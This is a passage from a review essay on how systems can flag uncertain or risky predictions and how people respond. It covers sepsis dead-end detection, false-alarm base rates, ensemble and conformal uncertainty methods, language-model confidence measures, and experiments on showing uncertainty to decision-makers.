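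*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) extends the original method to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes. The original uses an average, which can look acceptable even when a treatment sometimes goes very badly. The later version applies the worst-outcomes rule to each treatment, and a hospital can make it more cautious by averaging a smaller share of outcomes. A penalty also lowers the estimates for treatments that seldom appear in the data, to avoid overestimating how well they work.

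On records from 6,188 patients with sepsis, this version raised flags about ten hours earlier on average. Part of that lead is automatic, because the average of the worst outcomes can never be higher than the average of all outcomes, so with accurate estimates it crosses a given threshold at least as soon. Flags also came earlier by a similar margin for patients who survived.

A fairer comparison is how well each method separates the patients who died from those who lived. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Random guessing would score 0.5. The original method scored 0.66 and the new one 0.79. Adding only the penalty to the original method raised its score to 0.77, so most of the improvement didn't require modelling the whole distribution.

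Neither version has been tested on what matters most to a decision-maker, which is whether its warnings lead to better choices. A retrospective test can show that flags would have appeared more often before deaths than before recoveries, but not that a doctor who saw a flag would have chosen a different treatment, or that the different treatment would have helped. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments, and Fatemi and colleagues didn't ask clinicians to review the treatments their method would avoid. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes most of the evidence on using AI to guide fluids as retrospective and useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. Festor and colleagues also mention a trial of a kidney injury alert that showed possible harm in some settings.

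### False alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false flags if few options are dangerous. Suppose a system screens 10,000 options, of which 100 (1%) would cause severe harm. It flags 90% of the dangerous options (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of the safe ones (its specificity). It therefore flags 90 dangerous options and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 90 of its 1,080 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

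| Dangerous options | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags per 10,000 options | False flags per 10,000 options | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 1% | 100% | 90% | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 900 | 900 | 50% |

Catching every dangerous option hardly changes the share of flags that are false, because false flags come from the much larger group of safe options. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the false flags. A developer who wants people to believe the flags should therefore improve specificity first, although a stricter threshold usually misses more dangerous options.

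This is also why Fatemi and colleagues' low false-positive rates are less reassuring than they look. Their method identified 2.7% of non-surviving patients as being in a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. In a test group of 282 non-survivors and 2,660 survivors, it would correctly flag about eight patients and wrongly flag about five. Too many of the flags are wrong to justify stopping a patient's treatment, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against using them that way.

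Systems in use have the same problem. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, reports that in an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, only 12% of alerts were correct, which is about seven false alerts for every true one. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. It flags patients rather than treatments, but the same calculation applies to warnings about treatments.

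A flag that is right 8% of the time can still be useful. In the example, a flag raises an option's estimated chance of being dangerous from 1% to 8%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%. If a severe harm counts as a loss of 1,000 points, and a check would always reveal it in time to switch to an equally good option, checking a flagged option avoids an average loss of about 83 points. That may easily justify a two-minute phone call to a pharmacist.

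Someone who rejects every flagged option without checking gives up 11 safe options for each dangerous one they avoid. This does little harm if the next option is nearly as good, but a lot of harm if the flagged treatment is the only one likely to work. People who see 11 false alarms for each correct warning may also start to ignore the warnings.

### How well doctors spot unsafe advice without a flag

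A warning can help only with dangers that people would otherwise miss. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors miss them. They put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw what they believed was an AI system's recommendation. The researchers had written the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. For example, the unsafe advice for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure was a large increase in vasopressors.

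The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. The colleague would probably have caught the error, but the experiment didn't test that.

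No doctor saw a risk flag, so the experiment can't show whether one would have helped, but it does show how much room there was for improvement. The doctors let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and a flag would have had to catch some of those 13 to help with unsafe advice, since the doctors stopped the rest without one. They also stopped about 44 of the 152 safe recommendations, and a flag could have helped by reassuring them about that advice. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, however, since doctors disagree about the right doses, and the participants' own first choices for the same patient varied widely.

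Doctors' suspicions can produce false alarms too. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, and about 59% of the ones doctors stopped were unsafe. If only 1% had been unsafe and the doctors had behaved the same way, that 59% would have been about 3%. With so few unsafe recommendations, though, doctors would probably have become more trusting and might have missed a larger share of the unsafe ones.

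The conditions probably made detection easier than it would be on a real ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. But in one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind after the doctor had decided. Two doctors, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

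The screen also showed four explanations with every recommendation:

- how much better the system rated its advice than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of death
- the measurements that had influenced the advice most
- the three past cases that had influenced it most

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 looks when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a gap that could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

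The doctors nevertheless rated the explanations as useful, with an average of 3.2 out of 4, although they gave the past cases only 1.4. Their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at each explanation. The doctors seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the unsafe advice without using the explanations to find out what. Because every doctor saw all four explanations every time, the experiment can't show whether explanations made doctors more or less likely to stop unsafe advice.

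### Judging risk and caring about it

A risk warning may give someone a more accurate idea of the danger. It may also lead them to give danger more weight than other things they care about. Two people could agree that an option has a 6% chance of severe harm and still disagree about whether to take it, so a warning could change someone's decision even if they learn nothing from it.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested risk scores, which show a percentage for every case instead of flagging only the worst. Members of the public predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release and whether borrowers would fail to repay loans. Almost every way of presenting the score made predictions more accurate. However, participants couldn't tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they didn't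 rely on the score more when it was performing well.

An accurate prediction doesn't settle whether a judge should hold a defendant before trial, because the judge has to consider the defendant's liberty, job and family as well as the risk of another arrest. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, therefore ran a second experiment with 2,140 members of the US public. Some decided whether to release defendants, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. About half of the participants saw a risk score, which came with no recommendation.

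Green and Chen needed to know how risky each case seemed to the people making the decisions. Asking those people would have made them think about risk, which was the effect Green and Chen wanted to measure. Instead, they asked a separate quarter of the participants to estimate the risks and used the average estimate for each case. They could then compare decisions made with and without the score on cases that seemed equally risky.

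In the bail task, the score made people respond more strongly to differences in risk. When a defendant's perceived risk was 30%, people who saw the score were 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain them. At a perceived risk of 60%, they were 8.7 points more likely to do so. The overall detention rate fell slightly, from 44.5% to 42.1%. But in simulations based on the results, this stronger response to risk widened the gap between detention rates for Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

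In the loan task, the score lowered the average perceived risk of applicants from 38.5% to 24.3% and made people's predictions more accurate. The rejection rate barely changed, moving from 22.1% to 23.1%. Green and Chen estimated that it would have fallen to about 15% if the score had changed only people's predictions. But people became more likely to reject applicants at the same perceived risk. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. Green and Chen concluded that the score had also made people less willing to accept risk, which cancelled the benefit of the better predictions.

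Another possible explanation for the loan result is that the people making decisions may have mostly ignored the score. The people predicting risk had two reasons to follow it: they could earn a bonus for accuracy, and they gave their answers on the same percentage scale as the score. Neither applied to the people making decisions. If they mostly ignored the score, they would have kept rejecting about 22% of applicants, much as they did, even if their attitude to risk hadn't changed. This explanation doesn't fit the bail task as well, because decisions there became more lenient for low-risk defendants and harsher for high-risk ones.

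Giving more weight to risk isn't always a mistake either, since it can lead someone to choose option C over A. There is no agreed way to weigh risk against other goals in bail and loan decisions, so we can't tell from the experiment which group weighed them correctly. Green and Chen object that the score changed how much weight people gave to risk without anyone having decided that it should. The participants apparently didn't notice the change, since those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk even as they gave it more weight.

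The way a system presents risk can also affect judges, who have training and experience that these participants lacked. In Kentucky, judges setting bail already received predictions of each defendant's risk. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* (2025), adding recommendations changed their decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. A risk flag is more like those recommendations than a bare percentage, because someone has already decided how much risk is too much.

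## How can a system tell that a prediction depends on its model?

A prediction depends on its model when another reasonable model, built from the same records, would have predicted something different. Nobody can try every reasonable model, so systems estimate this dependence by comparing several models or by measuring how far a case lies from the records the model learned from.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

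An ensemble is a group of models that each make a prediction for the same case. To build a deep ensemble, developers train the same type of neural network several times on the same data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that only the random parts of training change, such as the network's starting values and the order of the training records. The system averages the predictions and treats their spread as epistemic uncertainty. The predictions should be similar where records are plentiful, but the random differences in training should make them diverge where records are scarce.

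Suppose five networks predict these chances of success for options B and C, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0:

| Option | Five predictions | Average | Average variance within models | Variance between models | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 55%, 88%, 90%, 95%, 97% | 85% | 0.1039 | 0.0236 | 0.1275 |
| C | 72%, 73%, 74%, 75%, 76% | 74% | 0.1922 | 0.0002 | 0.1924 |

The columns follow a standard formula:

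total variance = average variance within models + variance between their means

If a model predicts success with probability p, the variance implied by that prediction is p × (1 − p). B's lowest prediction is 55%, which gives 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The average of this variance across the five models is 0.1039, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The variance between models estimates epistemic uncertainty and is the average squared distance of the five predictions from their mean, 85%.

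Option C has the higher total variance because a quarter of similar cases fail, so a system that flagged options by total variance would mark C but not B. But the variance between models is more than 100 times larger for B. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 15 percentage points for B and 1.4 for C.

Most of B's spread comes from the one network that predicted 55%. The other four average 92.5%, with a standard deviation of less than 4 points. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, studied networks that replace slow engineering simulations. They note that the number of networks in an ensemble affects how stable the estimated variance is, and that only small ensembles are practical for such large models.

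The spread can also reflect how developers trained the networks. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows mathematically that, in some ensembles, the spread depends on how widely the developer scatters the random starting values. In the case it analyses, doubling the scale of those values would quadruple the reported variance even though the evidence stayed the same. Networks can also agree too much. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that learn from linked items, such as sensors on connected roads. The trained networks differed internally but made nearly the same predictions, and still did so when the data shifted and their errors grew.

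### Changing the data or the type of model

The networks in a deep ensemble are trained on the same records, so the spread of their predictions doesn't show how those predictions would change with a different sample of patients. Developers can estimate that change by bootstrapping. They draw many new samples from the original records, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and refit the model to each one.

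In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) used bootstrapping, which refits a model to resampled data, on two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. One was built from 40,830 patients and the other from 500 of them. The model built from 500 patients gave one patient a 24% risk of death, but the 95% interval across its refits was about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% couldn't tell whether the patient's risk was low or very high. Estimates for individuals are least stable for people with rare combinations of characteristics, even when the model performs well on average.

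Bayesian methods keep many versions of one model, weighted by how well each fits the data and how plausible it seemed beforehand. The system draws versions at random and compares their predictions. The comparison can reveal groups with too little data. Riley and colleagues cite a Bayesian model of emergency care after chemotherapy whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for patients from other ethnic groups. However, the result depends on the starting assumptions, and the full calculation is usually too slow for a large neural network.

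Dropout is an approximation that needs less computation. The system runs one trained network repeatedly on the same case, switching off a random set of its internal units each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. The spread shows how sensitive the prediction is to losing parts of the network. As Tangsali and colleagues point out, dropout doesn't compare the case with the training data, so the spread may stay small for an unfamiliar case.

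All these methods vary one type of model, but different types can be equally accurate and still disagree. Suppose one model predicts a drug's success mainly from age and another mainly from blood pressure. Both are right for 85% of past patients because most of the older ones had high blood pressure. They may give opposite predictions for an older patient with normal blood pressure, and the records may contain too few such patients to show which is right. Refitting the age model might never reveal this disagreement, because every refit could rely on age again. Developers have to try different types of model and decide how small a difference in accuracy to treat as equal.

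### Distance and the number of similar cases

A system can also check the records directly. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018) compares a case surrounded by records split equally between two outcomes with a case far from every record. A model might give both a 50% chance, but only the first figure would be based on much evidence.

They use a formula that depends only on the number of similar cases. For an outcome that is either success or failure, it is:

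uncertainty = 2 ÷ (number of similar cases + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 for an option with no similar cases, 0.33 for option B, which has four, and 0.002 for option C, which has 900. The same approach also estimates the chance of success and the standard deviation of that estimate. If three of B's four cases succeeded, the estimate would be 67%, well below the model's 85%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. For C, the estimate is 74%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

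A count of similar past cases can flag a prediction even when every model agrees, but it depends on how "similar" is defined. If all 900 of C's cases came from before a change in the drug's formula, the count would still be 900, even though those cases may no longer be comparable. Flags based on distance from a model's data can also be needless, because the model may still predict well there if the pattern it learned holds.

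With complex data such as images or shapes, a system usually measures the distance between features that a neural network extracts. Tangsali and colleagues combined a network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from known cases. They trained it on the airflow around fastback cars, which have a sloping rear, and then tested it on other body styles. Its uncertainty was concentrated around the changed rear of the car and was highest for estate cars. The method would fail if the network gave an unfamiliar shape the same features as a familiar one, because the distance between them would then be small.

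On that car dataset, the Gaussian process, dropout and a deep ensemble all tended to give higher uncertainty where the errors were larger. Across the three engineering datasets, how the methods compared depended on the dataset and the measure. A method that is good at finding errors within a familiar design may be poor at recognising a new design, so developers need to test it on the task they will use the flag for.

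### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a trained model's errors on cases held out of training to set the size of a range or a set of answers. Suppose a model predicts house prices and its developers test it on 99 held-out sales. They rank the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, which is $40,000. If the model predicts $500,000 for a new house, the system shows a range of $460,000 to $540,000.

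If the new house comes from the same population as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th held-out error. This is true however the errors are distributed and even if the model is bad, although a bad model's ranges will be wide.

For questions with a fixed list of answers, the system scores how badly each answer fits the case. It then uses held-out cases to set a threshold and keeps the set of answers that score below it, as *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes. A set with several answers indicates uncertainty. Even if the sets contain the right answer, they may not help people make better decisions.

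Neither version reliably separates ignorance from chance. The simplest range has the same width for every house, however unusual, unless developers scale it with another signal such as ensemble disagreement. Sets can make the wrong option look uncertain. Suppose the held-out cases lead a system to keep any outcome with at least a 20% predicted chance. The set for option C, which is well documented, would contain both success and failure, because failure has a 26% chance. The set for option B, which is poorly documented, would contain only success, so B would look more certain than C.

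Like calibration, the 90% guarantee is an average. If the range contains the truth in 95% of 900 ordinary cases and 45% of 100 rare ones, overall coverage is exactly 90%, even though the range misses the truth in most of the rare cases. *CLEAR* (2025) gives an example in which a method with a 90% target covers no more than about 70% of cases in one region of the data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage met the target on ordinary test images, but not for individual classes or when the mix of diagnoses changed. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that actual coverage can also fall below the target when the held-out sample is small.

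The guarantee also may not hold for the option someone chooses, because it applies to a case drawn at random. People usually pick the option with the highest prediction, and that prediction may be highest partly because the model overestimated it.

Coverage can fall sharply when a system is used in a new place. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage fell from 97% on the original data to 22% on patients from another hospital population. Two models looked decisive there because they gave a single answer for almost every patient, but about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. A hospital can detect such a drop by tracking coverage, but only after it learns the true diagnoses.

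### Turning an estimate into a flag

These methods produce a continuous estimate, while a flag is either on or off. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* (van Opstal, Kia and colleagues, 2024) uses several verbal classes instead. Its network predicts whether people with a first episode of psychosis will be in remission after four or ten weeks of treatment, and uses dropout to estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

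The system then uses fuzzy logic to combine the predicted chance of remission with a best-case and a worst-case chance. Fuzzy logic lets a number belong partly to two categories, so 70% might count as partly "medium" and partly "high". The system produces an adjusted probability and one of seven classes, running from "definite remission" through "probable remission", "unsure remission" and "unsure" to the three matching classes for no remission. If the model uncertainty is high, the adjustment can lower a prediction of 100% to as little as 60%.

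Van Opstal and colleagues measured what would happen if doctors ignored the less certain classes. The figures are medians across six prediction tasks:

| Predictions the doctor uses | Share of patients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All, split at a 50% chance of remission | 100% | 61% |
| All except "unsure" | 90% | 67% |
| Only "probable" and "definite" | 48% | 86% |
| Only "definite" | 16% | 95% |

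The impressive result in the last row is based on few people, since four of the six tasks had only 72 patients and 16% of 72 is about a dozen. The figures also come from repeatedly dividing up one trial's data, and nobody had yet tested the system on outside patients. Part of the gain would occur even without an estimate of model uncertainty, because predictions near 50% are wrong more often than predictions near 100%, so ignoring them raises accuracy. The table doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of estimating model uncertainty.

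The classes combine uncertainty from chance with uncertainty from what the model hasn't learned. A patient with a well-established 50% chance of remission and a patient about whom the model has learned little could both be labeled "unsure", so the doctor can't tell from the label which kind of uncertainty applies.

The best cut-off depends on what the person can do about a flag. With the five predictions for B and C, a cut-off at a standard deviation of 5 points flags only B, one at 1 point flags both, and one at 20 points flags neither. A low cut-off makes sense if checking takes a minute and a wrong choice could do lasting harm. If a team can check only ten options a day, it may do better to check the ten most uncertain.

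A fixed cut-off on the spread ignores whether the uncertainty could change the decision. Riley and colleagues suggest checking how much of the range of estimates falls on each side of the treatment threshold. In one of their examples, a patient with a head injury has a 59% predicted risk of death or severe disability, with an interval of 48% to 69%. The whole interval indicates high risk, so a flag might add little. In another, a man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The standard calculation gives 5.1%, but the average over the refitted models is 4.7%, so even a small amount of uncertainty reverses the recommendation.

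Option B needs a success rate of 74% to beat option C. Four of the five networks predict a higher rate than that, and one predicts a lower rate. A system could flag any option whose ranking would change under more than, say, a tenth of its models, which would include B.

### Confidence in a language model's answers

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. There is no obvious way to count similar cases for it, since a question can resemble its training text in many ways. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) distinguishes three other sources of confidence: the probabilities of the tokens, agreement across repeated answers, and the confidence the model states when asked.

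Token probabilities show how likely the model's wording was compared with the alternatives. The model calculates them anyway, so they take little extra computation, but many companies don't make them available to users. A high probability may also mean only that a phrase is common. *Certainty robustness* (2026) stresses that these probabilities reflect what sounds plausible given the training text, without a check against the facts. The probability of one wording can also be low because several others express the same answer. A variant avoids this wording problem by asking the model whether its answer is true and using the probability of the token "True".

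To measure agreement, the system generates many answers to the same question, with some randomness in the output. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 members of a graduate computer science course, with 50 answers per question in each run. The questions came from a mathematics competition and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

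On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. A smaller model that reasoned step by step was wrong on 28% of its high-agreement answers. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the smaller model's most common answer had the same content as before on only 35% of them.

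GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model that doesn't reason at length before answering, so its error rate is a poor guide to those of newer models. In a smaller test on 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of its high-agreement answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 20%. The answer key may also be wrong for some questions, which would overstate the models' error rates.

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and give the probability that each answer was right. It measured them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875.

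Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103 each. Five models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, mostly because it stated high confidence in wrong answers. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

A model can get a good Brier score through accuracy alone. One that was right 90% of the time and always stated 100% confidence would score 0.10, better than any model in the test, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to flag. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview showed some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It was right 82.7% of the time, and its score was better than the 0.143 it would have received by stating 82.7% for every answer.

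For a flag, giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones matters more than calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. The numbers are poorly calibrated, and anyone who read the 99% as a probability would be badly misled, but flagging every answer below 100% would catch every mistake.

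Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on simple two-way choices, such as whether a sentence came from speech or writing. The models' confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones about 65% to 90% as well as an ideal judge could have with the same information. By contrast, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence failed a validity test in all seven leading models examined, and that token probabilities separated right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence did.

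The two results come from different tasks and tests, so one doesn't refute the other. Training can also affect the results. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can worsen their calibration. Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and the probability of "True" on the same 50 GPQA questions and found no clear winner. A developer who wants to flag a language model's doubtful answers needs to test the signal on that model and on questions like those its users will ask.

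### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement between models can reveal only errors they don't share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, show this using artificial data with known true values. In one region, the data follow a complicated curve with almost no random variation. The networks in their deep ensemble all missed the curve in similar ways because training favoured simpler patterns, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The ensemble also treated its errors as random variation, which inflated the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. A person who saw those two estimates would conclude that more data couldn't help, even though the error came from the model.

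Models from different companies can share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual correlation among human forecasters. If three models have errors of equal size and a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with two-thirds if their errors were independent.

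*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tended to make more similar errors.

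An invented example shows how this affects what we can infer from a missing flag. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 predictions are badly wrong, and disagreement between models flags 10% of the accurate predictions, 90% of the errors that only some models make, and 10% of the errors that all of them make.

| Shared errors (of 100) | Unflagged predictions | Unflagged predictions that are wrong | Chance that an unflagged prediction is wrong |
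|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 836 | 26 | 3% |
| 80 | 884 | 74 | 8% |

Without the system, the chance of a bad error would be 10%. A missing flag is therefore fairly reassuring in the first row and almost worthless in the second. The models' predictions can't show which row applies, so developers can find out only by comparing past predictions with what happened. They may have too few outcomes to do that for unusual cases, where shared errors are most likely to go unnoticed.

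Option B could easily be such a case. If all five networks had shared the assumption that B follows the same pattern as less similar options, they might have predicted between 84% and 86%, and their disagreement would have been too small to trigger a flag. B would still have only four similar past cases, so a system that also flagged options with few precedents would catch it, provided its definition of "similar" didn't rest on the same mistaken assumption.

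## Do people decide better when told that a prediction is uncertain?

Most experiments on this question showed a probability or a range with every prediction instead of flagging only the doubtful ones. Nearly all the participants were members of the public, so the experiments provide little evidence about doctors or other specialists.

### A small gain in accuracy

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reported the clearest gain. Its 445 participants each made 40 predictions on one of three topics: whether people had a high income, were a good credit risk or would pass a course. One group had no AI help. A second group saw the answers of a model that was right in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the topic. A third group saw the same answers along with how uncertain each one was.

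People who saw the model's answers did much better than people with no help. Also showing the model's uncertainty raised accuracy further, by about a quarter as much. The test statistics imply a gain of about 0.27 standard deviations, which would put a typical participant who saw the uncertainty ahead of about 61% of those who saw only the answers. If showing the uncertainty had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still have appeared by chance 4.9% of the time, just under the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

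Participants who saw the uncertainty were also better at judging their own answers and took about as long to decide. But only seven of these 148 were more accurate than the model, compared with two of the 150 who saw only its answers, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The participants had the same information as the model, and almost all would have done at least as well by copying its answers every time.

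In a second experiment, Marusich and colleagues showed 600 people a single probability or a whole distribution, drawn either as a needle or as dots. Accuracy was about the same with all four displays, and they concluded that the benefit of showing uncertainty doesn't depend much on the format. However, everyone saw the uncertainty in some form, so the experiment couldn't confirm that showing it helps.

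Marusich and colleagues suggest that poor calibration may be one reason earlier experiments disagreed. They describe their own estimates as well calibrated, but their check doesn't establish that the stated probabilities matched how often the outcomes occurred. They calculated a Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the result, for each case and found that it was low when the model was right and high when it was wrong. This is true almost by definition, because on a yes-or-no question the score is below 0.25 whenever the model gives the true answer more than a 50% chance. The researchers also used the true answers to choose between ways of estimating uncertainty, and they acknowledge that their approach isn't suitable for real systems, which don't have those answers in advance.

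### Better-placed trust without better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that showing confidence scores affected people's trust in a model but not the accuracy of their decisions. The study asked 72 participants to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gained 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

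Seeing confidence scores made people more willing to accept the model's prediction when its confidence was high than when it was low, even if they had to decide whether to hand a case to the model before seeing its answer. But their final decisions were no more accurate, perhaps because they knew little that the model didn't.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants extra knowledge by leaving marital status out of the model and pointing out that only the participant could see it. But this probably couldn't have helped people much, because including marital status only raised the model's accuracy from 83% to 84%.

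*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with more recent AI. The study compared groups of 20 people on visual puzzles and on law-school admission questions, chosen so that the AI was right 60% of the time. On the law-school questions, people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer were right 47.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its chosen answer. The probabilities seemed to make people more sceptical of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They answered correctly 35.0% of the time instead of 27.5% when the AI was wrong, but 55.0% instead of 62.5% when it was right.

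On the visual puzzles, people who saw the probabilities had the highest accuracy of any group, at 60.5%, but the differences between the groups with AI help could have been due to chance. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a simple rule would have been right 69.5% of the time. The rule took the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Participants saw the same probabilities, so they seem to have missed useful information. But the researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so it might do worse on new puzzles.

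### What people already know

People who know a subject might be better at deciding when to override an uncertain prediction. Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, in which 201 people identified plants and animals in 32 photographs. Participants chose one of six labels, then saw the AI's ranking of the labels and could change their answer. About half also saw a probability and a coloured bar for each label.

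People who saw the probabilities were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for people who saw only the ranking. The two groups were about equally confident, at 58% and 56%. The AI's top label was right for 59% of the photographs, so on average both groups would have done better by always choosing it.

The probabilities raised accuracy from 46% to 53% on plants and from 59% to 63% on animals, but the gain on animals could have been due to chance. Participants rated their knowledge at 2.0 out of 6 for plants and 3.4 for animals, so the probabilities may have helped more on the subject people knew less about, but the two gains were too similar to be sure. People were also already nearly as accurate as the AI on animals, so they had less to gain from it. Among people who saw the same kind of photograph, those who rated their knowledge higher didn't gain more accuracy from the probabilities.

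Seeing the probabilities raised confidence among people who claimed to know little about animals and lowered it among people who claimed to know a lot. This was probably an improvement, since people who claimed more knowledge were generally more confident but not reliably more accurate.

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 190 people to estimate the monthly rents of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's estimate. Most participants also saw a curve showing how likely other rents were according to the model. The 69 participants who had lived in the area made first estimates that were closer to the model's, and they changed them less. Their final estimates were about as close to the model's as everyone else's.

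People who saw a curve gave final estimates that were on average $49 closer to the model's than those of people who saw only the model's estimate. That is 1% to 2% of the rents in the practice examples. People moved closer to the model's estimate even when the curve was very wide, and even when it had two peaks and showed almost no probability at the rent marked as the model's prediction. If people respond to option B in the same way, showing them its range of 55% to 97% could make them more likely to believe the 85% prediction.

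The 52 people with a strong background in machine learning changed their estimates most when the curve was narrow, while other participants responded about equally to every curve. But each group included only eight to 15 of these experienced people.

McGrath and colleagues measured agreement with the model, so their experiment can't show whether estimates became more accurate. They drew the curves by hand and awarded accuracy bonuses using the model's own estimates as the true rents. By contrast, a later experiment they cite, by Leffrang and Müller (2021), found that people were less willing to follow forecasts of hospital bed use when the display made the uncertainty more prominent.

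### Why the results differ

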